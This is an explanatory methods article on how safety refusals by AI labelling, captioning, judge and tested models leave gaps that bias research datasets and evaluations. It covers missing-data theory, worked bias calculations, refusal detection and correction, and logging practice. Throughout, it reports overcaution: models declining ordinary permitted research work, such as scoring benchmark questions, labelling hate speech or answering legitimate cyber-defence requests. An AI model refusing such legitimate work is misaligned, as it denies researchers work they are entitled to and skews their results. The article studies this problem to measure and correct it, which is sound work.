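# How safety refusals in AI tools bias the datasets and evaluations built with them

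## What a refusal is and how missing data distort results

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, now do much of the repetitive work of research. They label social media posts as hateful or harmless, describe photographs, write exam questions and grade other models' answers. Their developers train them to decline requests that look dangerous or offensive, and providers often run a separate safety classifier before or after the model. A researcher studying hate speech, violence or self-harm may therefore find that the tool sometimes declines to process the material being studied. This response is called a refusal, and it leaves the item in the dataset without a label, caption or score.

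Statisticians call this problem missing data. Some survey respondents skip the question about income, and some patients drop out of a drug trial. These people may differ from those whose data are complete. Refusals create the same problem, except that a safety rule determines which data are missing.

### Where refusals enter a study

What a refusal removes depends on the model's task. The most familiar task is labelling. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 responses to harmful prompts and used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify them by how the responding model had refused. GPT-5.5 itself refused to classify 0.5% of the responses, around sixteen, so those rows have no label. Losing sixteen rows can hardly change a result, but losing several percent of a dataset can, when most of the loss comes from one kind of content.

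When a model refuses an image, the dataset lacks a caption or rating for it. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested whether models can predict the emotions that pictures evoke in viewers, but the filters of two commercial models blocked some of the pictures. GPT-4.1 blocked only nudity and explicit erotic scenes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked corpses, accident victims and flayed animal carcasses. The blocked pictures are presumably among those that viewers react to most strongly, so the filters removed one end of the scale that the study was meant to measure.

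Some studies have a model write material such as test questions, rewritten sentences or mock posts. Missing items are easy to overlook in these studies because nobody keeps a list of what the model never wrote. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit human-written posts on contested topics, and some refused when a post contained hate speech or other offensive content. The study removed all such cases "to avoid biasing our results". Dropping every item with a missing value is called complete-case analysis. It avoids bias here only if the refused posts resembled the edited ones, which is unlikely for hateful posts, or if the study aimed only to describe posts that models agree to edit.

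Refusals can also come from the tested model, the one whose ability or behaviour an evaluation measures. The sixteen models that Li and colleagues prompted did the whole task in 17% of cases, part of it in 4% and none of it in 77%, and a safety filter stopped the remaining 2%. High non-compliance is unsurprising because the prompts were harmful by design. It ranged from 95% on violent crimes to 47% on specialised advice. When a refusal replaces an answer in a test of ability, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the question as missing, as wrong or as a result in its own right.

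The last place refusals can occur is in the judge model, which grades the tested model's answers. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, found that their judge, Anthropic's Claude, never scored two of the six safety questions in a Portuguese benchmark, whatever answer it had to grade. In eight earlier result files, the average for that category was therefore based on four questions instead of six, and nobody had noticed. Refusal rates also vary widely between judges. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, asked twenty-five judges which of two passages better answered a query about COVID-19. One version of Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of these calls and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, while the other twenty-three judges declined none. This task is not obviously dangerous, so researchers cannot assume that refusals occur only in datasets of hate or gore.

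### Refusals and other non-answers

A model may return no answer for reasons other than safety. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish a safety refusal, where the model could comply but declines a harmful or disallowed request, from what they call epistemic abstention, where it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. For example, if a dataset contains a reply without the original post, it may be impossible to tell whether the reply is hateful, and a model that says so is abstaining. The distinction goes back at least to *Cannot or Should Not?*, in which von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted more than 8,600 refusals from public training datasets into sixteen categories under those two headings. They gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive because both reasons can apply at once,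 as when a text-only model declines to draw a graphic picture.

Dataset builders should still try to separate abstentions from safety refusals, because abstentions are concentrated among ambiguous items and safety refusals among sensitive ones. Pooling them obscures both patterns. The wording of an output only partly shows which kind it is. Among the non-compliant responses that Li and colleagues coded, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% pointed to the provider's rules, 1% claimed a lack of ability and 23% gave no reason. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 92% gave no reason.

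A filter block comes from the separate safety classifier, and the model may never have processed the item. The researcher often sees only an error or an empty output. It makes sense to record blocks separately from the model's own refusals, because the two systems react to different things and a provider can change one without changing the other. A study repeated after such a change can lose different posts, even though the model has the same name.

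Partial refusals are harder to handle. The tool does some of the job but withholds, softens or moralises about the rest. For example, a caption might describe a man lying on a pavement but leave out the blood. Whether that caption counts towards coverage (the share of items with a usable output) depends on what the study needs from it. Li and colleagues coded each response by what it did for the user, regardless of how it was worded, and this rule also suits datasets. Under it, a response that opens with an apology and then completes the task counts as compliance, but a friendly response that changes the subject does not.

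### The response indicator and Rubin's three mechanisms

Three symbols are useful for describing how refusals distort a result. Let $Y$ be the value the study wants for an item, here 1 if a post is hateful and 0 if it is not. Let $X$ be the information the researcher has for every post, answered or refused, such as its length or the social groups it names. Let $R$ be the response indicator, which is 1 if the tool answered and 0 if it refused. Coverage is then $P(R=1)$.

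In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data by what $R$ depends on. Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when $R$ is unrelated to any of the data:

$$P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1)$$

*Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a questionnaire on which a random printer error hides a question. A similar case for refusals would be a faulty filter that blocks everything for an hour while posts arrive in random order. The missing data would make the study's estimates less precise but would not bias them.

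Values are missing at random (MAR) when the recorded variables account for any link between missingness and the missing value:

$$P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$$

The name "missing at random" (MAR) misleads many readers, since the gaps can be highly systematic. Suppose a tool refuses 20% of the posts that name group A, whether or not they are hateful, and no others. Suppose also that 30% of 5,000 posts about group A are hateful, against 10% of 5,000 posts about group B. The true prevalence is 20%, but among the answered posts it is 1,700 out of 9,000, or 18.9%, because group A is underrepresented. The answered posts are still representative within each group, so the analyst can recover the 20% by computing each group's prevalence separately and restoring the groups' original weights. This works as long as every kind of post has some chance of an answer, a condition called positivity. The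 two questions that Claude never scored for Menezes and colleagues violate this condition. Refusal there depended on the question and not on the answer under review, which fits the definition of MAR, yet reweighting the other four questions cannot supply the missing scores.

Values are missing not at random (MNAR) when $R$ depends on $Y$ even among items with the same $X$. For example, two posts may have the same length and name the same group, but one is hateful and the other complains about hatred. If the tool refuses the hateful post more often, the refusals are MNAR. It is reasonable to suspect that safety refusals are MNAR, because a safety system reacts to something close to the label that the researcher wants.

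The missing-data mechanism depends partly on what the researcher records. If a tool refuses to label posts that contain slurs from a list, the missing labels are missing at random (MAR) when the researcher records which posts contain those slurs, and missing not at random (MNAR) otherwise.

Researchers disagree about which kind of missing data refusals are, and sometimes a single paper treats them as more than one kind. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tested a method for estimating the ability of models from incomplete test results. Their appendix groups safety refusals with network delays and rate limits as external failures, and simulates them as missing completely at random (MCAR). It also includes a missing-not-at-random (MNAR) simulation, meant to cover test items that trigger safety mechanisms, which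 hides every wrong answer to a randomly chosen set of questions. If refusals replace only wrong answers, a model's accuracy on the questions it answered is too high. Both simulations are legitimate stress tests of a statistical method, but neither is evidence about how refusals occur in practice.

The limited evidence available suggests that refusals are not MCAR. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine models on rewriting hateful sentences in a harmless form. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, refused 3.7% of the sentences in one dataset and 32.5% in another, HateXplain. If refusals were random, the rate would not be about nine times as high in one dataset as in the other. HateXplain contains many more words for social and ethnic groups, and the researchers suspect that these words trigger refusals. However, the datasets also differ in other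 ways, so the figures do not show which feature of the text was responsible, and the results may not apply to labelling, which is a different task from rewriting.

A researcher can use the answered items to refute MCAR in this way. Distinguishing MAR from MNAR, as Hughes and colleagues stress, is impossible from these items alone because the comparison requires the missing values. For that, the researcher needs knowledge of the tool or labels from another source.

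### How far a mean moves

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 are hateful. An AI tool refuses to label 30% of the hateful posts and 2% of the others, and it labels the rest correctly. It therefore refuses 600 hateful posts and 160 others, leaving 9,240 labeled posts, of which 1,400 are hateful. The measured prevalence of hateful posts is 1,400/9,240 = 15.2%, while the true prevalence is 20%. The estimate is about a quarter too low, even though the tool labeled 92.4% of the posts and made no labeling errors.

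The size of such an error follows from a short derivation. By definition, the covariance of $Y$ and $R$, a measure of how far they move together, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,R) = E[YR] - E[Y]\,P(R=1)$$

The product $YR$ equals $Y$ for an answered post and 0 for a refused one, so $E[YR] = E[Y \mid R=1]\,P(R=1)$. Putting this into the first line and dividing by $P(R=1)$ gives the bias of the complete-case mean:

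$$E[Y \mid R=1] - E[Y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,R)}{P(R=1)}$$

In the example, $E[YR]$ is 0.14, since 1,400 of the 10,000 posts are both hateful and answered. The covariance is 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.924 = −0.0448. Dividing by 0.924 gives −0.048, which matches the 4.8-point gap between 15.2% and 20%.

The same bias has another form that is easier to reason with:

$$E[Y \mid R=1] - E[Y] = P(R=0)\,\bigl(E[Y \mid R=1] - E[Y \mid R=0]\bigr)$$

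The bias equals the refused share times the gap between answered and refused items. Of the 760 refused posts, 600 (78.9%) are hateful, against 15.2% of the answered ones. The gap is −63.8 points, and 7.6% of that is again −4.8. If the tool had refused 7.6% of all posts regardless of whether they were hateful, coverage would have been the same and the bias zero. Coverage therefore gives only the refused share, while the gap also depends on the refused posts, about which the tool has supplied no information.

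The number of posts appears in neither formula. With 9,240 answers, the usual 95% confidence interval around 15.2% runs from about 14.4% to 15.9%, far from the true value. Ten million posts would narrow the interval but leave it centred on the same wrong figure.

### Comparing two groups

Researchers are often less interested in a prevalence than in a comparison. Using the same tool on both sides sometimes cancels out the error, but not always. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 posts are about group A and 5,000 are about group B, with 1,000 hateful posts in each set. The tool now refuses 40% of the hateful posts about group A and 20% of those about group B. It still refuses 2% of the harmless posts in both sets, so total refusals are again 760.

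| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hateful posts refused | 400 | 200 |
| Other posts refused | 80 | 80 |
| Posts labelled | 4,520 | 4,720 |
| Labelled hateful | 600 | 800 |
| Measured prevalence | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Hateful posts per harmless post (odds) | 0.153 | 0.204 |

The true prevalence of hate is 20% in both groups, but the measured figures differ by 3.7 points. Group A seems to attract less hate than group B because the tool more often declines to label hate aimed at group A.

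Whether refusals bias a comparison depends on the estimand, the quantity the study is trying to estimate. The odds ratio, the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other, is less easily biased by missing records than a difference in prevalence. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) collects the conditions under which the odds ratio remains unbiased in large samples when incomplete records are dropped. One is that missingness depends only on the outcome. Epidemiologists have long relied on this in case-control studies, where they might recruit nearly every patient with a rare disease but only a small fraction of healthy people. A tool that answers 70% of hateful posts and 98% of harmless ones likewise samples the two kinds at different rates.

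To see why, write $p_g$ for the true prevalence in group $g$ and $a_{yg}$ for the chance that the tool answers a post with label $y$ about that group. The odds among the answered posts are

$$\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} \cdot \frac{a_{1g}}{a_{0g}}$$

If refusal depends only on the label, the second factor is 0.70/0.98 in both groups and cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's. If the true prevalences are 30% and 10%, the measured ones are 23.4% and 7.4%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 16, while the odds ratio stays at 3.86. If the true prevalence is 20% in both groups, the measured prevalence is 15.2% in both, so the difference also stays the same, at zero.

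In the table, the second factor is 0.60/0.98 for group A and 0.80/0.98 for group B, so it no longer cancels, and the odds ratio comes out at 0.75 instead of the true value of 1. Refusal now depends jointly on the label and the group, and Bartlett and colleagues find that the odds ratio is generally biased in this case. The exception they name is when the chance of a complete record is the product of one part that depends on the group and another that depends on the label. This would happen, for example, if a filter blocked a tenth of all posts about group A and the model then refused 30% of the hateful and 2% of the harmless posts that got through, regardless of group.

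The exception is narrower than it sounds because it requires the chances of an answer to multiply, while researchers usually think in refusal rates. If the tool refuses posts about group A twice as often, both when they are hateful (40% against 20%) and when they are not (4% against 2%), the effect looks even across labels, but the odds ratio still falls to 0.77.

Hatefulness also comes in degrees, which weakens the result further. Hughes and colleagues warn that the protection fails when a yes-or-no outcome is made by splitting a continuous score at a cutoff and missingness depends on that score. Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome*, studied such data when missingness depended on both the exposure and the score. They found that the bias in the odds ratio was generally small, though not under all conditions.

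Refusals can cause this problem even if the tool ignores which group a post is about. Suppose it refuses 50% of severely hateful posts and 10% of mildly hateful ones. If 750 of the 1,000 hateful posts about group A are severe, it refuses 375 + 25 = 400 of them. If only 250 of the 1,000 about group B are severe, it refuses 125 + 75 = 200. These are the numbers in the table. An analyst who checked would find that the tool treats equally severe posts about the two groups alike, but would still report an odds ratio of 0.75.

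## Detecting and recording refusals

The calculations so far assumed that the response indicator $R$ was known. The researcher actually has to infer $R$ from whatever the tool returned, which may be a polite sentence, an error code or nothing. An undetected refusal can enter the dataset as a caption or label, and a usable answer mistaken for a refusal is lost.

A sensible order is to save everything the tool returns, separate out the cases blocked by a filter, classify the remaining text, check a sample by hand, and store the outcome as a variable for every item.

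### What a text search cannot find

Researchers should save the raw output before any code parses it, along with the stop reason and any error code. Many providers use the stop reason field to record why an output ended, for example because the model finished, reached the length limit or triggered a safety filter. Error codes help distinguish filter blocks from timeouts and rate limits, which are unrelated to the content and often disappear on a second try. When the provider fills in these fields, researchers can identify filter blocks without analyzing the text.

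They also reveal refusals that contain no text to search. If a script turns an empty output into a default value, such as 0 for "not hateful", the refusal is recorded as a label. Published accuracy figures for refusal detectors may not cover such cases. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), for example, excluded empty and garbled outputs when it compared its detectors with human labels. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* counted them as refusals. One of its nine models, gpt-oss-20b, had a refusal rate of 8.9% when editing Twitter posts, while no other model exceeded 1.9%. Because this rate includes malfunctions, it does not show whether the model was more cautious or failed more often.

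A fallback is harder to notice because the answer looks normal but comes from another model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, when a weaker model replaced Claude Fable 5, sometimes in the middle of a task, the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log event.

A model can also refuse part of a task without the final text showing it. For example, a researcher might send fifty posts in one prompt and get back forty-seven labels. Unless each label includes its post's identifier, the researcher's script may attach labels to the wrong posts. Comparing the identifiers sent with those returned shows which posts were not labeled. For longer tasks, the researcher needs a log of every step.

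### Keyword lists and length thresholds

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the output for typical refusal phrases, but some lists of phrases are too broad. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models against malicious fine-tuning, counts an output as a refusal if it contains any of six phrases, including "cannot", "sorry" and "it is not". In a captioning study, this rule would misclassify the valid caption "it is not clear who is holding the knife". In a labelling study, the model's explanation may quote the post, so "cannot" in a hateful post could make a valid label look like a refusal.

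A list can also be too narrow in ways that are hard to spot. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models what should be done in situations such as housing and caregiving that involved American or North Korean people. The study's search pattern included "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote some refusals with a curved one, which computers store as a different character, so that entry did not match them.

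The pattern missed twenty refusals, all in responses about North Koreans, because they used a different form of apostrophe. It found 71 refusals, 38 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans, a ratio of 1.15. After the researchers converted the apostrophes to one form, the count rose to 91 and the ratio to 1.76 (58 to 33). The matching rule in *SLDR* has the same weakness, since it converts text to lower case but does not standardise apostrophes.

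The position of a phrase also helps distinguish refusals from substantive answers. In a second dataset from Kashif and colleagues, the search flagged 67 responses, and a hand check confirmed 63 as refusals. All 54 responses that began with a refusal phrase were refusals. Of the 13 with the phrase further in, nine were refusals and four were substantive answers. Counting only phrases at the start would have removed the four false alarms but missed nine refusals.

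The same study also flagged any response under 50 characters, but this caught nothing that the phrases had missed. Length is a poor criterion for labelling tasks because a valid answer may be a single word. A better method is to check whether each output is one of the permitted labels and examine any that are not. A length threshold can also miss long refusals. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to write harmful text about 41 demographic groups. Refusals from Llama 3.1 averaged 13 to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those from Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged over 100. Refusals were longer on average when the request targeted men than when it targeted other genders, so a length threshold could miss more refusals for one group than another.

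Keyword lists work better when researchers build them from the model outputs they are studying. Khorramrouz and Levy collected each model's most frequent responses and confirmed by hand which were refusals. Searching for these phrases classified about 72% of all responses, and a language model sorted the rest. To find rarer wordings, a researcher can adapt the method that von Recum and colleagues used to collect refusals. They converted every text in the dataset into a numerical vector that represents its meaning, then looked for texts close to known refusals. A language model checked the candidates, and the researchers repeated the search from the larger set of refusals.

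### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A trained classifier or a general-purpose language model can recognise refusals that contain no standard phrase. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared string matching with WildGuard, an open classifier that detects refusals. The test used responses to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. WildGuard matched the human consensus 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for string matching.

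The gap was larger in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a biosecurity study with 200 hand-labelled responses, where a keyword search found only 56.4% of the refusals. GPT-4o and the SORRY-Bench classifier, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise refusals, both agreed with the human labels much more often than the keyword search did.

| Detector | Outputs checked | Agreement with human labels | Source |
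|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 200 responses | 77.5% | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* |
| SORRY-Bench classifier | The same 200 | 90.0% | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* |
| Prompted GPT-4o | The same 200 | 94.0% | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* |
| Keywords | XSTest responses | 90.0% | *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* |
| WildGuard | XSTest responses | 96.3% | *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* |
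| WildGuard | 50 responses | 96.0% | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* |
| Majority vote of three detectors | The same 50 | 90.0% | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the responses differ in difficulty and in how many are refusals. None of the checks involved a model labelling posts or captioning images. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing AI applications, warns that classifiers trained on generic data may miss refusal patterns specific to an application.

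A classifier's results also depend on what it was built to detect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tested LlamaGuard-3, which judges whether content is harmful, as a refusal detector. On fine-tuned models, it usually found fewer refusals than string matching did. The exception was a base model, one not trained to follow instructions, where string matching found a refusal rate of 0.4% and LlamaGuard-3 found 3.2%. Base models do not reliably use the stock phrases that string matching depends on. The paper still prefers string matching for refusals, partly because other researchers can reproduce it exactly, whereas a proprietary model may change.

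A model prompted to detect refusals needs a question that fits the task. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* asked Llama 3.1 70B whether each output could itself be a social media post. An output that could be a post did not count as a refusal, however much it moralised. The researchers found that this worked better than keywords. They ran the check twice and recorded a refusal if either run detected one, which catches more refusals but also produces more false alarms.

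Keyword searches tend to miss refusals, while models tend to flag responses that aren't refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the keyword search missed 41 of 94 refusals but wrongly flagged only 4 of 106 other responses. The SORRY-Bench classifier missed 7 and wrongly flagged 13. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, the three-detector vote made five errors, all false alarms. When a prompted model labels the responses, its own refusals to do so also need a code.

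### Partial refusals and other borderline outputs

A high overall score can hide poor results on partial refusals. Khorramrouz and Levy used an automated method to sort responses into refusal, compliance and partial refusal, and two people outside the research team labelled 500 of them by hand. The annotators agreed on 97.2% of refusals and 78.6% of compliant responses, but on only 48.6% of partial refusals. On F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the automated method scored about 98 out of 100 for refusals and between 52 and 59 for each of the other two classes. Its overall score was still 92 because 86% of the sample were refusals.

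Refusals are hard to record partly because they are hard to define. Khorramrouz and Levy define a partial refusal as a response that does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer or an ethical warning, so annotators must decide how much commentary is enough. *Blind Refusal* (2026) asked instead whether a response helped, deflected or refused outright. Two reviewers coded 200 cases with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Khorramrouz and Levy's overall kappa was also high, at 0.84, even though their annotators disagreed on most partial refusals. The overall figures therefore don't show whether it is easier to code what a response does than how it sounds, and studies should report agreement for each class.

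A comparison between groups can depend on how borderline responses are counted. In the second dataset from Kashif and colleagues, the models refused 43 of 180 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 180 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. Another 8 responses about North Koreans and 28 about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered. If these counted as refusals, the totals would be 51 and 48, and the ratio would fall to 1.06. The researchers recommend recording such responses as a third category.

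Requests for clarification cause similar problems. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had Google's Gemma 3 complete sentence fragments from Wikipedia and counted 1,743 refusals in 13,206 responses, or 13.2%. Of these, 38 (0.3% of all responses) were explicit policy refusals, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. The researchers argue that ambiguity cannot explain the evasions, since they were more common when the prompt described the user as Black than when it described the user as white. This difference is good evidence that the stated identity affected the responses, but it does not show that safety training was the cause. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) instead classed replies that only asked for clarification as ambiguous. It counted answers to harmful requests as refusals if they left out the actionable details.

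Dataset builders need written rules like these before they classify anything. Storing clarification requests, disclaimers and withheld content under separate codes is safest, because researchers can merge codes later but cannot split them without rereading the outputs.

### Checking a sample by hand

A simple random sample may contain very few refusals, so it is more efficient to draw separate samples from flagged and unflagged outputs, and from groups where errors seem likely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) oversampled long refusals, responses without refusal keywords and cases where only one model had refused. The annotator did not see the automated label or the model's name. The annotator confirmed 59 of 66 responses that two automated classifiers had both labelled as full or partial refusals.

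The sample of unflagged responses is essential because only it can reveal missed refusals. Kashif and colleagues searched all unflagged responses for other refusal phrasings and found none, but they did not draw a random sample, so they could not estimate how many refusals they missed.

Results from a stratified sample also need reweighting. Haq and Saldías checked 168 responses that their keyword list had flagged as refusals and 336 that it had not. One reviewer found three missed refusals and the other found two. The paper reports that the list found 98.5% of refusals, which is correct for the sample. But the sample had two unflagged responses for every flagged one, while the full dataset had about fourteen. Applying the average miss rate of 2.5 in 336 to the roughly 24,700 unflagged responses gives about 180 missed refusals, which would mean the list found closer to 90% of the total. This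 estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two or three missed refusals.

### Correcting the refusal rate for detector error

Two error rates determine how far a detector misstates the refusal rate. Sensitivity, written $s$, is the share of true refusals that the detector flags. Specificity, written $c$, is the share of other outputs that it leaves unflagged. If the true refusal rate is $p$, the measured rate $m$ is the sum of correctly flagged refusals and false alarms:

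$$m = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$p = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

We can apply the error rates from *A Blind Spot in Alignment* to the earlier dataset of 10,000 posts with 760 refusals, a true rate of 7.6%. The SORRY-Bench classifier had a sensitivity of 87/94 = 0.926 and a specificity of 93/106 = 0.877. The keyword search had a sensitivity of 53/94 = 0.564 and a specificity of 102/106 = 0.962.

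| | Keywords | SORRY-Bench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True refusals flagged, of 760 | 429 | 703 |
| Other outputs flagged, of 9,240 | 349 | 1,133 |
| Measured refusal rate | 7.8% | 18.4% |
| Corrected refusal rate | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The SORRY-Bench classifier correctly labeled about 90% of the responses in the validation sample, but its estimate of the refusal rate in this dataset is more than double the true rate. Almost half of the validation sample consisted of refusals, whereas this dataset has twelve usable outputs for every refusal, so most of the outputs the classifier flags are false alarms. Correcting for its error rates gives (0.1836 + 0.877 − 1)/(0.926 + 0.877 − 1), or 7.6%. The keyword search gets close to the true rate only because it misses 331 refusals and wrongly flags 349 usable outputs, and these errors nearly cancel.

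The correction is exact here because the example assumes exact error rates. But 13 false alarms among 106 responses are compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 7% to 20%. Across that range, the corrected refusal rate falls from 13% to zero. When refusals are rare, researchers therefore need to hand-label many outputs that are not refusals. They should also draw these outputs from their own study, since a detector's error rates on biosecurity prompts may not hold for captions or hate speech labels.

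Comparisons between groups need an error rate for each group. The faulty apostrophe pattern detected 38 of 58 refusals in responses about North Koreans, a sensitivity of 66%, and all of the refusals in responses about Americans. Dividing both counts by the pooled sensitivity of 78% would raise them by the same factor and leave the ratio of North Korean to American refusals at 1.15. Dividing each count by its own group's sensitivity recovers the correct ratio of 1.76.

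Even a perfect correction of the refusal rate does not identify which items the detector misclassified. For results that depend on individual labels, a researcher can calculate how much error would overturn the conclusion. *RAW* (2026), a study of how users behave after a refusal, did this for responses wrongly flagged as refusals. For GPT-4 Turbo, the researchers estimated with a formula that the result would change sign once 31.5% of the refusal labels were wrong. When they altered the labels and reran the full analysis, the sign changed at 17.6%, still 3.9 times the observed disagreement between two detectors. For missed refusals, the error needed to change the result was in some cases only 1.2 to 1.5 times the observed disagreement. *RAW* lists partial refusals as the main remaining risk.

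### What to store and log

The dataset should keep a row for every item sent to the tool, including those without a usable output. One column holds the label, which stays empty for refused items. Another holds the response class: answered, refusal, partial refusal, filter block, abstention or technical failure. A third names the model that actually answered. Keeping every row preserves each item's text, length and group, which the researcher needs to test whether refusals depend on the content.

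For each call, the log should record:

- The exact model version, since a general name may point to a different model later.
- The date and time, in case the provider later changes its filter.
- The filter settings, including defaults. Khorramrouz and Levy ran Gemini with its adjustable filters off and again with them blocking only high-risk content. The mix of responses hardly changed, but other prompts might give a different result.
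- The full prompt, including any system instructions, and the sampling settings. In Haq and Saldías, adding a sentence that described the user as a white male sales executive raised the refusal rate, by their broad definition, from 4.5% to 20.7%.
- The software wrapper (the program through which the researcher reaches the model) and its version. A prompt that produced a refusal through Anthropic's direct interface could produce a fallback answer in Claude Code.
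- The number of retries and the output of each attempt. If a model refuses an item half the time and the attempts are independent, a script that allows three attempts will record a refusal in only 12.5% of cases.

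## Text labelling: testing whether refusals follow the content

Once every item has a response indicator, the researcher can test whether refusals depend on the label the study wants. Text has an advantage over most missing data here, because the researcher still has the post the model refused to label, whereas a survey respondent who skips the income question leaves no record of their income.

### Whether refusals are MAR or MNAR

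The case for treating refusals as missing at random (MAR) is stronger than it first looks. A labelling model receives the post and the instructions, but not the label that human annotators would choose. Whatever makes it refuse one post and answer another must lie in the text or in the randomness of its output. If $T$ is the full text and $Y$ is the human label, then

$$P(R=1 \mid T, Y) = P(R=1 \mid T)$$

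This is the definition of MAR, with the text as the recorded information. MAR holds even if the model refuses hateful posts far more often than harmless ones, because hatefulness can affect the model only through the words of the post.

The argument has two small gaps. If a model's training data included a public corpus and its labels, the model may have learned information about $Y$ that is not in $T$. The equation can also fail if the researchers want the label the model itself would have given. For example, in a run where the model takes an ironic post literally, it may be more likely to refuse and would also have been more likely to call the post hateful.

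A much bigger problem is that analysts don't adjust for the full text. Because almost every post is unique, they summarise posts with a few variables, such as length, the group named and whether a slur appears. Refusals are MAR given these variables only if the variables capture everything in the text that affects both refusal and the label.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such summaries can miss. The researchers analysed 2,390 requests for help from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the three models refused 291 (12.2%). The researchers then trained classifiers to predict refusals from different kinds of information. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly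 chosen answered one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Information used to predict refusal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Offensive security terms and statements of authorisation | 0.572 |
| Which type of model received the request | 0.623 |
| The researchers' keyword-based annotations | 0.669 |
| Embedding of the full request | 0.827 |
| Embedding and annotations together | 0.842 |

Embeddings, which are numerical vectors that represent the meaning of a text, predicted refusals far better than the annotations did. An analyst who adjusted only for the annotations would therefore omit much of what drives refusal. The refusals would then be missing not at random (MNAR) only if the omitted features are also related to the label, as they probably are in a hate speech study.

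The other obstacle is positivity, which fails for any kind of post that the model always refuses. A model that runs without randomness either always answers a given text or always refuses it, so conditioning on the full text makes MAR true but violates positivity for every refused post. Conditioning on coarser variables restores positivity but makes MAR less plausible.

Comparing each refused post with answered posts that have similar embeddings is a reasonable compromise. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, an average of 32.7% of a refused request's ten nearest neighbours were also refusals, against a base rate of 12.3%, so about two thirds of the neighbours had answers. But the model may still have refused everything in some clusters, which an average would not show. Similar posts can also have different labels. A post that uses a slur may have almost the same embedding as one that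 quotes the slur to object to it.

MNAR is the safer working assumption for a study that records only a few variables. Researchers would then need to measure how far the refusals depart from MAR.

### Why answered posts cannot settle the question

Suppose 1,000 posts have identical recorded features. The tool answers 800 of them and correctly labels 160 of those (20%) as hateful. The table shows two possibilities for the 200 posts the tool refuses.

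| | Refusals are MAR | Refusals are MNAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful among the 800 answered posts | 160 | 160 |
| Hateful among the 200 refused posts | 40 | 140 |
| Refusal rate for hateful posts | 20% | 46.7% |
| Refusal rate for other posts | 20% | 8.6% |
| True prevalence of hateful posts | 20% | 30% |

The researcher would see exactly the same data in both cases. The prevalence among posts with features $X$ is

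$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X) = P(Y{=}1 \mid X, R{=}1)\,P(R{=}1 \mid X) + P(Y{=}1 \mid X, R{=}0)\,P(R{=}0 \mid X)$$

The data give every term on the right except $P(Y{=}1 \mid X, R{=}0)$, the share of refused posts that are hateful. MAR is the assumption that this share equals the share among answered posts. Labelling more posts with the same tool would not test this assumption.

### Comparing refusal rates across recorded features

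The easiest test is to tabulate refusal rates by every recorded feature, including language, source, date and target group. A clear difference rules out missing completely at random (MCAR) and shows which variables the analysis needs to adjust for, but it cannot rule out missing not at random (MNAR).

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, the study of models rewriting hateful sentences, applies this test to the groups that the texts target. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% across its models and three English corpora. The researchers divided the refusal rate for each target group by the overall rate. Averaged over models and corpora, this ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex.

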